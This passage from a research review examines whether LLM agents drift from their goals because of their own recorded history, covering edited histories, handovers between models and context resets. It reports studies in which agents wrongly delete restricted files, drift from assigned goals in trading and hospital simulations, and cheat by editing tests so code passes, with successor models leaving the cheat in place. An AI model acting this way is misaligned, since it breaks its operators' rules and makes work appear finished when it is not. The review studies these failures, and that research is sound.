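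Some randomness remained even at a temperature of 0. When 60 of the edits with the largest effects were repeated, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. The selection of conversations also favours improvement. In 157 of the 237, the model had failed a task with only two possible scores, so an edit could raise the score from zero but not lower it.

On average, replacing an individual reply helped 31.5% of the time, made no difference 57.6% of the time and did harm 10.8% of the time. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation hardly mattered, so an engineer who always deletes the oldest or the newest replies would probably miss many of the harmful ones.

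### What the replay leaves out

All these replays keep the user's messages exactly as recorded, even though the user wrote some of them in response to replies that the experimenter has removed. Suppose a model guesses a delivery date and the user answers, "No, the second date I gave you." If the experimenter replaces the guess with "Acknowledged", the user is now correcting a guess that is no longer there. A real user would have written something else, and the conversation might have gone better or worse.

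Li and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the effect of changing the replies while the recorded user messages stay the same. This is the right comparison for testing whether the text of earlier replies influences a model, but it does not show how much better the conversation would have gone if the model had replied differently from the start. Restarting with all the instructions in one message would remove the early guesses too, but it would also change the user's messages.

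For an agent, the same problem applies to tool results and files. If the experimenter removes the edits to "billing" from the record but leaves a test result that depends on them, the context contradicts itself. The half-converted files can also mislead the agent, as they can after a reset. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that researchers had established self-conditioning using planted histories without an environment, so they could not separate the effect of the record from the effect of the world it describes. With the coding agent, an experimenter could vary the record and the files independently, giving four combinations.

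### From sums to goals

A model that gives a wrong total has failed at its task, but there is no sign that it was pursuing a different goal. The arithmetic results therefore don't show that a record of ignoring a limit makes an agent more likely to ignore it again.

Other experiments suggest that a model's conduct also carries over to later answers, perhaps more strongly than its factual errors do. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 model on the same question after different kinds of earlier behaviour. Refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) carried over to the next answer more than false statements did.

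In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model playing a controller saw either its own earlier transmissions or the correct ones. With an overloaded prompt and its own transmissions, it began answering "Roger" and missed a required handoff to another facility. It gave the handoff correctly when the experimenters restored the correct transmissions. With simpler prompts, it performed about equally well overall with either history, so the effect depended heavily on the prompt.

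An agent can also repeat an action that serves no goal. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool request just after it has failed. When the error message quoted the failed request, the models became about twice as likely to make it again, and telling them not to repeat it did not help. The most likely explanation is that they were copying text. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency in agents to imitate their earlier responses as if they were examples. In the same situation, agents did this more strongly when the context was longer. Length and self-conditioning may therefore amplify each other instead of adding up, as they do in the earlier worked model.

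*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of rule-breaking. An agent worked through a queue of ten items, such as files to delete, and some types of item were off limits. The seventh item was always restricted, for instance a file under a legal hold. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct either way. The table shows how often five of the 13 models then wrongly acted on the restricted item.

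| Model | After an ordinary item | After an item with a lifted restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Violations rose in all 13 models, although in two of them the rise could be due to chance. The percentages come from the settings that produced the largest effect in each model, so they may overstate what a typical user would see.

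The third item differs between the two columns, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent's own action. To isolate it, Tian and colleagues took runs in which the agent had acted on the item with the lifted restriction and changed only that recorded action, to skipping the item or asking the user. The models then became more likely to do the same with the restricted item. Changing the recorded action on an ordinary item had about a fifth as much effect on skipping. The agents were therefore repeating their own recorded actions, mainly when the earlier case resembled the new one.

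This looks more like a misreading of the rule than a change of priorities. When Tian and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most models that broke the rule described the restricted item as allowed. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect. Where they compared the two, this removed more of the effect than restating the rule did. These agents could also misread the rule more easily than the coding agent can, because their instructions never stated it and they had to infer it from the items.

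These results suggest that removing an agent's off-goal actions may not be enough to clean its history. Suppose the user permitted the coding agent to make one edit to "billing" at step 20, and it did. That edit was correct, but it could still lead the agent to treat later edits there as permitted. An engineer who removed only the forbidden edits would leave this precedent in place. The worked model also leaves out its effect, because it counts only off-goal actions. The model further assumes that influence grows steadily with the number of such actions, but in these experiments one precedent was enough to influence the agent and three more added little.

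Reasoning does not always remove this kind of carry-over. Tian and colleagues also tested four models with reasoning turned on, as customer service agents for a phone company. Just after correctly lifting a line suspension, all four were more likely to lift a similar one that they should have left in place than they were after making a different kind of permitted change. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a larger benefit from reasoning in a task where agents must not move or delete locked files. Violations became more common as the task went on without reasoning, but stayed rare with it. That experiment did not edit the agents' histories, so reasoning may have helped them keep track of the locks rather than made them less influenced by their own earlier actions.

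Results with plainly harmful actions vary even more. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models a list of three harmful earlier actions, such as buying a leaked exam, and asked them to choose the next action. With a neutral prompt, six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, never chose a harmful option in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful option in 76% of them.

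Gemini's figure does not measure self-conditioning, because the experiment had no comparison with a harmless history under the same prompt. The figure also fell to 47% when the options came in a different order. The user's message described the earlier actions instead of presenting them as the model's own turns, so even the results of zero don't show how a model would respond to harmful actions in its own record.

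### Whether the history looks natural

A planted history may not resemble what the model would have written. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 apologized for the random filler in its history, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It accepted the filler as its own but noticed that it was nonsense. A model that notices something odd in its history may stop following it, so a planted error could have less effect than a real one.

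*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier output. The researchers chose harmless preferences that the models expressed consistently, such as independent games over blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the inserted texts, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) likewise reports that trained chat models recognize and react to their own text.

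Models that simply continued a conversation almost never mentioned the planted text, but they often departed from it. In 28% of the cases where Wang and colleagues planted a complete earlier reply, Opus returned to its usual preference without identifying the reply as foreign. An experimenter who only asks the model whether its history looks real would miss these cases.

Returning to a usual preference doesn't prove that the model has noticed anything. Its preference may just be too strong for one contrary reply to overcome. The same could happen when an experimenter plants forbidden edits in the record of an agent that rarely makes them. That agent might go back to obeying its limit at once, while an agent that had drifted on its own would keep making forbidden edits. The experiment would then underestimate self-conditioning in the agents that drift.

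Real off-goal histories avoid that problem, but they probably also contain whatever led the agent off its goal, such as a failing test or a misleading comment. If the agent keeps editing "billing", it may be responding to that cause rather than to its own earlier edits.

Small edits to real runs are a reasonable compromise. Tian and colleagues changed only one decision in the agent's record. When an experiment needs longer replacements, they should come from the same model, because Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar style was one of the main cues models used to identify planted text. Hidden formatting marks also revealed some planted text. For the coding agent, the experimenter could take permitted edits from another of its runs and match their length and format to the text they replace. The experimenter could then test on separate copies whether the agent can tell the edited record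 from an untouched one.

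## Experiments that pass one agent's history to another

An experimenter can also do the reverse of a reset by keeping the agent's history and changing the model that reads it. With the coding agent, an experimenter could take the record at step 100, including the forbidden edits to "billing", and have a different model choose step 101. This is easy because the record doesn't have to show which model wrote it.

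If the new model stays in "reports" when it works from its own record but edits "billing" after reading the old model's record, something it inherited caused the drift. If two models read the same record and only one drifts, the difference must come from the models' weights or settings, such as whether they reason before acting. The invented figures below show how often two models might edit "billing" in the ten steps after a handover.

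| | Reads A's record | Reads B's record |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% |

With their own records, the two models differ by 60 percentage points. Switching A to B's record accounts for 30 of those points, and then replacing A with B accounts for the other 30. If the model is replaced first, that change accounts for 40 points and switching the record accounts for 20. Both the model and the record matter, but there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them, because switching to B's record has more effect on A than on B.

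### A simulated investment fund

Arike and colleagues introduced this method in a trading simulation. The agent manages investments for a fictional company, Apex Capital, and its system prompt sets one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter. The agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it has tools to look up emissions, buy, sell and check the company's total assets. The two goals conflict. In one sample quarter, the high-emission stocks are forecast to grow 8% to 11% and the low-emission stocks less than 2%.

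In some runs, the agent also receives news articles and emails that favor the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that environmental investing is costing retirees money. None of these messages contains an instruction to change goals. After the agent drifts, it also receives articles praising the company's new direction.

The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four drifted heavily under this pressure when the system prompt stated only the profit goal. They drifted much less when it also said that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions.

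A second test, goal switching, was harder. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profits until the company managed $5 billion, and then to minimize emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The agent had to notice by itself when the total passed $5 billion. The first phase lasted from 2 to 64 steps and the second always lasted 10. Agents drifted more in the second phase when the first was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or about 86,000 tokens.

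### Drift through action and inaction

Two scores measure the drift. Both compare the agent with a baseline run in which it pursues only the assigned goal, without pressure or earlier holdings. The first score, drift through action, covers what the agent buys. If it puts 80% of its available money into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The second score, drift through inaction, covers what the agent fails to sell. If stocks from the first phase make up 45% of its final portfolio in the test and 5% in the baseline, the score is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. A negative difference counts as zero.

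An agent can score perfectly on drift through action and badly on drift through inaction. Suppose it enters the second phase with $100 million in high-emission stocks and receives another $2 million in each of the ten quarters. It spends all the new money on low-emission stocks but sells nothing. If the baseline agent buys and holds only low-emission stocks, the drift through action is 1 − 1 = 0. Ignoring price changes, the drift through inaction is 100/120 − 0 = 0.83.

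Real agents also drifted more through inaction than through action, across models and conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost no drift through action when no one pressured it, but the longer the first phase lasted, the more of its old stocks it failed to sell.

At the end of each goal-switching run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was generally following, and its answers mostly matched its behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini usually did when it was also under pressure. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases of its instructions in detail and then said that it was now investing purely for returns, so testing its recall of the instructions would not have revealed the problem.

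### Filler, noise and exchanged records

Three further experiments looked for the cause of the drift after goal switching. The first replaced the whole first phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents then drifted much less than they had after a real first phase, and only slightly more when the filler was longer. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction. So distance from the system prompt explains little of the original drift, but the experiment doesn't rule out the narrower version of dilution, in which only text about the task competes with the goal.

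The second experiment kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's messages, tool requests and tool results with a sentence of random strings. This time drift rose with the number of replaced steps. Arike and colleagues concluded that agents match patterns in their context, which is close to self-conditioning. However, the first score also counts a failure to invest as drift, so an agent that copied the noise and never used a tool would get the worst possible score without pursuing profits. The experiment shows that agents can copy the form of their earlier replies, but not that they adopt a goal from them.

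The statistical evidence for this conclusion is also weak. For each model, the study correlated the drift in the noise experiment with the original drift across five lengths of the first phase. Five of the six correlations it could calculate were between 0.70 and 0.89, and the sixth was 0.16. With filler, the correlations ranged from −0.48 to 0.77. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one did. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that most were not significant and call the evidence suggestive. Even a strong correlation would be limited evidence, because any two scores that rise with length are correlated.

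In the third experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had drifted least, and GPT-4o mini, which had drifted most, each continued from the other's records of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less than with its own records at every length tested. Sonnet drifted through action, which it had never done with its own records. A large gap between the two models remained whichever records they used, so their weights mattered too. Most of the individual differences were not significant.

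The exchanged records contained no drift, because both models were following instructions when they maximized profits in the first phase. Something else in the records must have made the next model more or less likely to drift. Arike and colleagues suggest that Sonnet referred to the final goal in its reasoning while working on the temporary one, which would have left reminders for the next model. Length can't explain GPT-4o mini's improvement, since Sonnet's records were longer, at 39,000 tokens after 32 steps compared with 30,000 for GPT-4o mini's.

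Each model supplied only one recorded first phase, which was the starting point for 20 runs. Those runs show how much the second phase varies, but not how much GPT-4o mini's first phase would vary if it were repeated. If the one GPT-4o mini record was unusually misleading, it would affect all 20 runs that started from it.

The inherited portfolio might also have caused some of the drift, because an agent with more old stocks has more to sell. To check this, Arike and colleagues emptied the context after the first phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Without any pressure to drift, the agents barely drifted through action, and their drift through inaction did not clearly rise with the length of the first phase. The portfolio alone was therefore not the main cause.

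### Newer models taking over a drifted run

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon and colleagues repeated the simulation with newer models. These models showed almost no drift when working alone toward profit for 30 steps under pressure to cut emissions instead, but GPT-4o mini still drifted. Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and continued it for ten steps, with the same goal and the same kind of pressure.

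The study's drift score depends on what the agent holds at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned)/total

An agent with $20 million in goal-aligned stocks and $100 million in other stocks scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (−80/120) = 0.83, even if every recent purchase followed the goal. A model that takes over this portfolio starts with a high score and can reach zero only by selling the other stocks.

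The table compares the takeover with two other tests. In the goal reversal test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions, without announcing the change. In the test of conflicting instructions, the system prompt set the profit goal and the first user message asked for low emissions.

| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After goal reversal | With conflicting instructions |
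|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Named the goal but did not reliably return to it | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |
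| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Did not reliably return to the goal | Kept the old goal | Usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Named the goal but did not reliably return to it | Usually adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt more often than without thinking |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal | Third best at following the system prompt |

These models had stayed on goal when they worked alone, so something they inherited caused the drift. Since they inherited the same run, their different responses must come from the models themselves. GPT-5.1 resisted drift most consistently. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step first phase and ten steps of the second before the newer models took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. When the first phase was 16 steps long, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking also did.

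The takeover doesn't show which part of the inheritance was responsible. The new models took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio and read a record of its purchases, its written reasons for them and the articles praising its new direction. Self-conditioning, pressure from messages and unfinished work could each have contributed. It would have helped to also test the newer models on a GPT-4o mini run that had stayed on goal, and on the drifted portfolio without the record. All ten repetitions in the main experiment started from the same drifted run, so they provide little evidence about other runs.

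A model may also resist the influence of an inherited record because it recognizes that it didn't write the text. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 records of seriously misaligned actions, it denied having written 88% of them.

Menon and colleagues expected agents to drift more when they read their own messages, but the results don't settle this. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o mini's record but abandoned the goal when it read its own. The two tests can't be compared directly because goal reversal used a shorter history and a new system prompt, and the old purchases in that history were correct when the agent made them. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the conflict and wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It kept buying for profit when thinking was off.

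The test of conflicting instructions predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B was third best at following the system prompt over the user but was among the models that drifted most. This isn't very surprising, because much of the misleading text in the takeover appears as the model's own earlier turns. A model can rank the system prompt above the user without having a rule for how much weight to give those turns.

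### Naming the right goal and keeping the old stocks

Several agents stated the right goal and put their new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong stocks they already owned. In one goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its only objective and called two low-growth stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then decided not to sell them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

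Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told agents to use their whole budget, including earlier investments, and the same models had returned fully to the goal in other settings. But this is a narrower failure than buying more of the wrong stocks, and two other explanations are possible.

One explanation is that the original prompt was ambiguous. The study repeated the takeover with that prompt, which lacked the sentence about earlier investments. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal with the clearer prompt but did not fully return with the original. Much of its apparent drift therefore came from uncertainty about whether the goal covered stocks it already held. The clearer prompt made little difference to most of the other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it.

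The other explanation is that an agent might plan the sales but fail to complete them, because selling takes extra tool requests with the right names and amounts. This doesn't fit Qwen3-235B's stated reason well, since the model decided against selling before it tried. The older models also drifted very little when they had a portfolio of old stocks and an empty context, so they could evidently carry out the sales. Running the newer models with an empty context would show whether the record stops them from selling.

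The coding agent would fail in an equivalent way if it stopped editing "billing" but left the earlier edits in place. That counts as drift only if its instructions include undoing them, so an experimenter should specify before the handover whether they do and score new edits separately from old ones.

### Why thinking helps only in part

Thinking removed the effect of planted errors on running sums, but it gave only partial protection in the trading simulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o mini's drift when thinking was off. With thinking on, it could identify the right goal but did not reliably return to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed thinking to adopt the reversed goal, but in the longer goal-switching test it drifted both with and without thinking. Because these comparisons keep the model the same, they have fewer confounding differences than comparisons between model families.

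The difference probably has to do with how much each task depends on the record. Unlike a model keeping a running sum, a trading agent can't ignore its earlier decisions, because it has to deal with the portfolio they produced. The trading prompt also told agents to reason out loud, so GPT-4o mini's arguments for drifting stayed in the context, and a thinking model that reads them has to reject those arguments as well as a pattern of actions.

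### The emergency room

Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its goal is to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they are, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity push it to treat the sickest first. Drift is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient comes first. If the order is insured, uninsured, insured, uninsured, one of the four pairs is wrong, so the drift is 0.25.

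Models recovered more easily here than in the trading simulation. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. In the goal-switching version, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover fully. When the models worked alone under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking were the least reliable of the newer models.

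The study suggests that the models' own values, the length of the simulation or the simpler choices could explain the difference. Trained concern for sick patients probably doesn't explain the better recovery, because it would have pulled the models away from the assigned goal. The queue was also easier to repair than a portfolio. An agent could reorder every waiting patient in one step, and patients left the queue as doctors saw them, so less of the earlier agent's work remained.

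### Handovers between models in practice

Companies already switch models during a task to save money or to use a more capable one. Researchers have therefore begun to measure handovers outside these simulations, although they mostly measure how well models perform the task rather than whether they keep to its goals.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had each of nine models write the final reply in conversations that the other models had started, and compared its score with the one it got when it wrote every reply itself. On a benchmark where users add instructions over three turns, handovers changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Inheriting another model's history can therefore also help. GPT-5-nano scored 6 to 13 points higher when it took over from any of the other models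 than when it continued its own conversation.

Some of that gain comes from the scoring method, which also counted how well the first model had followed the earlier instructions. A better first model could therefore raise the score without affecting GPT-5-nano's reply. A second benchmark scored only the last answer to a series of questions about a passage, and there the largest changes were between four and five points out of 100.

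To separate the two models' effects, Khraishi and colleagues modelled each change as an overall average plus one number for the first model's influence and another for the second model's susceptibility. This accounted for about 70% of the variation on each benchmark. Influence on one benchmark correlated at about 0.6 with influence on the other, but for susceptibility the correlation was only about 0.2. With nine models, both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a model that is easily led on one task may not be on another. The trading and emergency-room results also suggest this.

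Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, looked at which habits pass from one model to the next. They measured how far a model's behaviour moves toward that of the model it replaces:

shift = (behaviour after handover − own usual behaviour)/(earlier model's behaviour − own usual behaviour)

A model that normally writes four-word search queries might write seven-word ones after taking over from a model that writes ten-word ones. The shift is then (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. In a shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's record, it mentioned it almost as rarely as that model did. The smaller model mentioned the budget more often than usual after inheriting the larger model's record.

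A model seems to pick up how often its predecessor referred to the task's limits, which could affect whether it keeps to them. This supports the earlier suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's records contained useful reminders. Success rates also moved toward those of the earlier model, even in runs where both histories had the same pattern of successes and failures. But Choi and colleagues note that matching outcomes does not make the histories or the state of the environment identical, so the changed habits may not have caused the shift.

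*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) separated the first model's record from its work. One model started a coding task and another finished it. The second model always inherited the edited files, but received the full record in some runs and no record in others. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Handover | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Files and full record | Files only |
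|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Removing the earlier model's record helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one and hurt when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. The size of the effect varied a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol did 16.2 points worse after inheriting Luna's files and record than when it worked alone, and removing the record recovered 12.2 of those points. Opus did 10 points worse after taking over from Haiku, and removing the record recovered only 3.2, so much of Opus's loss may have come from Haiku's files.

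The files-only version also included a message telling the second model that a previous agent had worked on the task, while the full record gave no sign that the model had changed. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the message, since a model might question work more readily when told that another agent did it. An experimenter could test this by adding the same message to the full record.

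*SWE-Residual* (2026) reports that three coding agents failed more than 60% of the time when they started from another agent's unfinished work, on tasks they had completed from a clean start. That figure probably overstates the harm, because an agent that has solved a task once may still fail on a second clean attempt.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing inherited rule-breaking in current models. Each model took over a task from a weaker model that had already cheated, for example by changing a test so that its code would pass. The new model had to find, repair and report the problem. Five leading models succeeded in 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Takeover scores ranged from 98% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5.

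Most failures were in coding, where the five models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of the 56, the cheat was still in the final code, often after the new model had pointed it out, much as Qwen3-235B had named the stocks it should sell and then kept them. These results measure whether a model repairs earlier misconduct, not whether it starts cheating itself, so they are closer to drift through inaction than through action.

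In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed the new model what the earlier one had changed. The new model then left edited test files in place in only 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 before. But when the earlier model had added code that returned a wrong answer to pass a faulty test, the new model left that code in place in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 before. This suggests that the new models had probably not noticed most of the edited tests earlier, but they often kept the wrong answers even after seeing the change.

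## Experiments that cut the context or start afresh

A reset changes so much at once that its success is hard to interpret by itself. The most useful evidence comes from a benchmark that compares a fresh start with two kinds of restatement on the same tasks.

### One task delivered in five ways

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one at a time. In one math problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. If a model answers before the message about melting arrives, its answer will probably be three hours instead of the correct five.

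Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks and found that scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one fresh prompt, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions lost little information. The researchers also tested two kinds of restatement on two models and four of the tasks (code, database queries, function calls and math).

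| What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instructions in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces joined in one fresh prompt | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all of them | 66.5% | 76.6% |

A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so models that received the task in pieces had several attempts. They still did much worse than models that had one attempt at the joined prompt.

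The final restatement closed about half of the gap between the pieces and the joined prompt. Repeating the pieces at every turn closed only a fifth of it for GPT-4o and a third for GPT-4o-mini, although the last message in that version also contained every piece. The final restatement may have done better partly because it came as an extra turn, which gave the model another attempt.

The final restatement and the joined prompt give the cleanest comparison, because the last message is essentially the same and only the earlier conversation differs. GPT-4o failed 40.9% of the time when the instructions came in pieces, and the final restatement prevented about 43% of those failures. With the joined prompt, GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on tasks it also failed when the instructions came in pieces, the joined prompt would have prevented at least 78% of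 the original failures. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures are 32% and at least 69%.

### What a restatement leaves in place

The final restatement puts the whole task in the most recent message, yet the models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than with a fresh prompt. Missing text and distance from the instructions can't explain that gap, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the scores. Self-conditioning is the obvious candidate, because that conversation contains the model's own premature answers. In the earlier worked model, a restatement makes the goal more salient but doesn't change the agent's record.

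Some other results also fit self-conditioning better than dilution. The loss appeared even when the instructions came in two pieces, so it doesn't require a long context. It did not appear when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document a few sentences at a time, a task in which new text adds to the earlier answer without changing it. On code, even the correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions had come in pieces, which suggests that the models were patching earlier attempts instead of starting again.

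Laban and colleagues also found that models did worse when they answered early. On code and math, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. But a correct first attempt ends the conversation, so if the fifths were measured against each conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth. That alone would produce part of the pattern.

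The results of Li and colleagues complicate the case for self-conditioning. In the same kind of conversation, replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text, without restating the task, raised scores only slightly on average. If the model's own replies caused most of the remaining gap, that edit should arguably have helped more. The two studies used different models, which could explain the difference. Removing the replies may also help much more once the task is in one place, or the user's scattered messages may cause part of the gap. An experimenter could find out by replacing the replies with neutral text and then adding the final restatement, which neither study did.

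Reasoning didn't help either, although it had removed self-conditioning from the running sums. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their single-message scores, about the same as the other models. Laban and colleagues suggest that reasoning models did no better because they write longer replies, which contain more assumptions.

The benchmark shows that repeating a complete and correct instruction can leave much of the damage from an earlier conversation in place. It doesn't quite measure goal drift, because the model, unlike the coding agent, doesn't know the full task at the start and so can't abandon it.

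### When a fresh start changes the search

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the comparison with such systems. They tested ten LLMs on 750 questions that each require several facts, using seven retrieval methods and a version without retrieval. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

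| Retrieval method | Original question | Pieces joined in a fresh prompt | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 36.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 45.4 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| HippoRAG (looks up names in a graph) | 45.6 | 44.2 | 40.8 |
| None | 23.0 | 20.5 | 19.0 |

With BM25, the fresh prompt did worse than the conversation because the search found fewer relevant passages. BM25 found only 18.6% of them when it searched for the joined pieces, compared with 35.3% in total during the conversation, when it searched again at every turn. Searching for the original question, which was worded differently from the joined pieces, found 45.6%. Someone who saw only the final scores might wrongly conclude that the old context had helped the model reason.

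The effect of a restatement also depends on the search. A final restatement recovered 92% to 123% of the loss with three of the seven methods, all of which first extract names or keywords from the query, and 7% to 39% with the other four. A reminder can therefore work by improving a search, without giving the goal any more influence over the model.

Retrieval doesn't explain all of the loss. Handa and Azad also compared pairs of runs in which the system found every relevant passage, both for the original question and during the conversation. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower (62.1 versus 73.7). These pairs made up only about a quarter of all pairs and came mostly from the easier questions. The models also had to pick out the relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

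Without retrieval, splitting the question over several turns lowered scores by only 1.5 points compared with the joined prompt, far less than in the original benchmark. One possible reason is that these models guessed less. In the runs with retrieval, they asked for clarification in about 41% of turns, whereas models in the original benchmark usually attempted an answer in their first reply on most tasks.

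A coding agent also searches for files, so a reset can change which ones it reads. If the new prompt mentions "date format" and the search returns the function in "billing" first, the fresh agent may start with the file it should leave alone.

### Resets triggered by uncertainty

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, reset the conversation whenever the model suddenly became less certain. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

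H = −Σ p × ln(p)

H is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.33 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The system averages H over all the tokens in a reply. When the average rises by more than a set threshold from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages up to that point into a single prompt. A new instance answers that prompt, and the conversation continues without the old replies.

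The tasks came from the benchmark of Laban and colleagues, and the reported gains are large. But Khalid and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the earlier study instead of running the no-reset conversations themselves. This is a serious problem because, by their own figures, GPT-4o had only about one reset per 51 pieces. A task had about six pieces, so at most 12% of its tasks can have included a reset.

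| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in pieces, from the earlier study | 44.3 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Average score with resets | 71.8 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| Gain in points | 27.5 | 24.2 | 21.0 |
| Largest possible share of tasks with a reset | 21% | 12% | 16% |

Resets could have added only about 12 points to GPT-4o's score, even if each one had turned a 0 into 100, so at least half of its gain must come from other differences between the studies. One difference is that Khalid and colleagues used an older version of GPT-4o, but the studies used the same versions of the other two models.

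A smaller experiment with Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because it compared resets triggered by uncertainty with resets at random times and resets after every five pieces. On function calls, accuracy rose by 12.5 points with the uncertainty trigger, 4.5 with random resets and 8.5 with the fixed schedule, but with only 50 questions, chance could easily produce differences of that size. On database queries, accuracy rose by 40 points with the uncertainty trigger and 26 with the fixed schedule, but the trigger also caused more than twice as many resets (96 versus 44).

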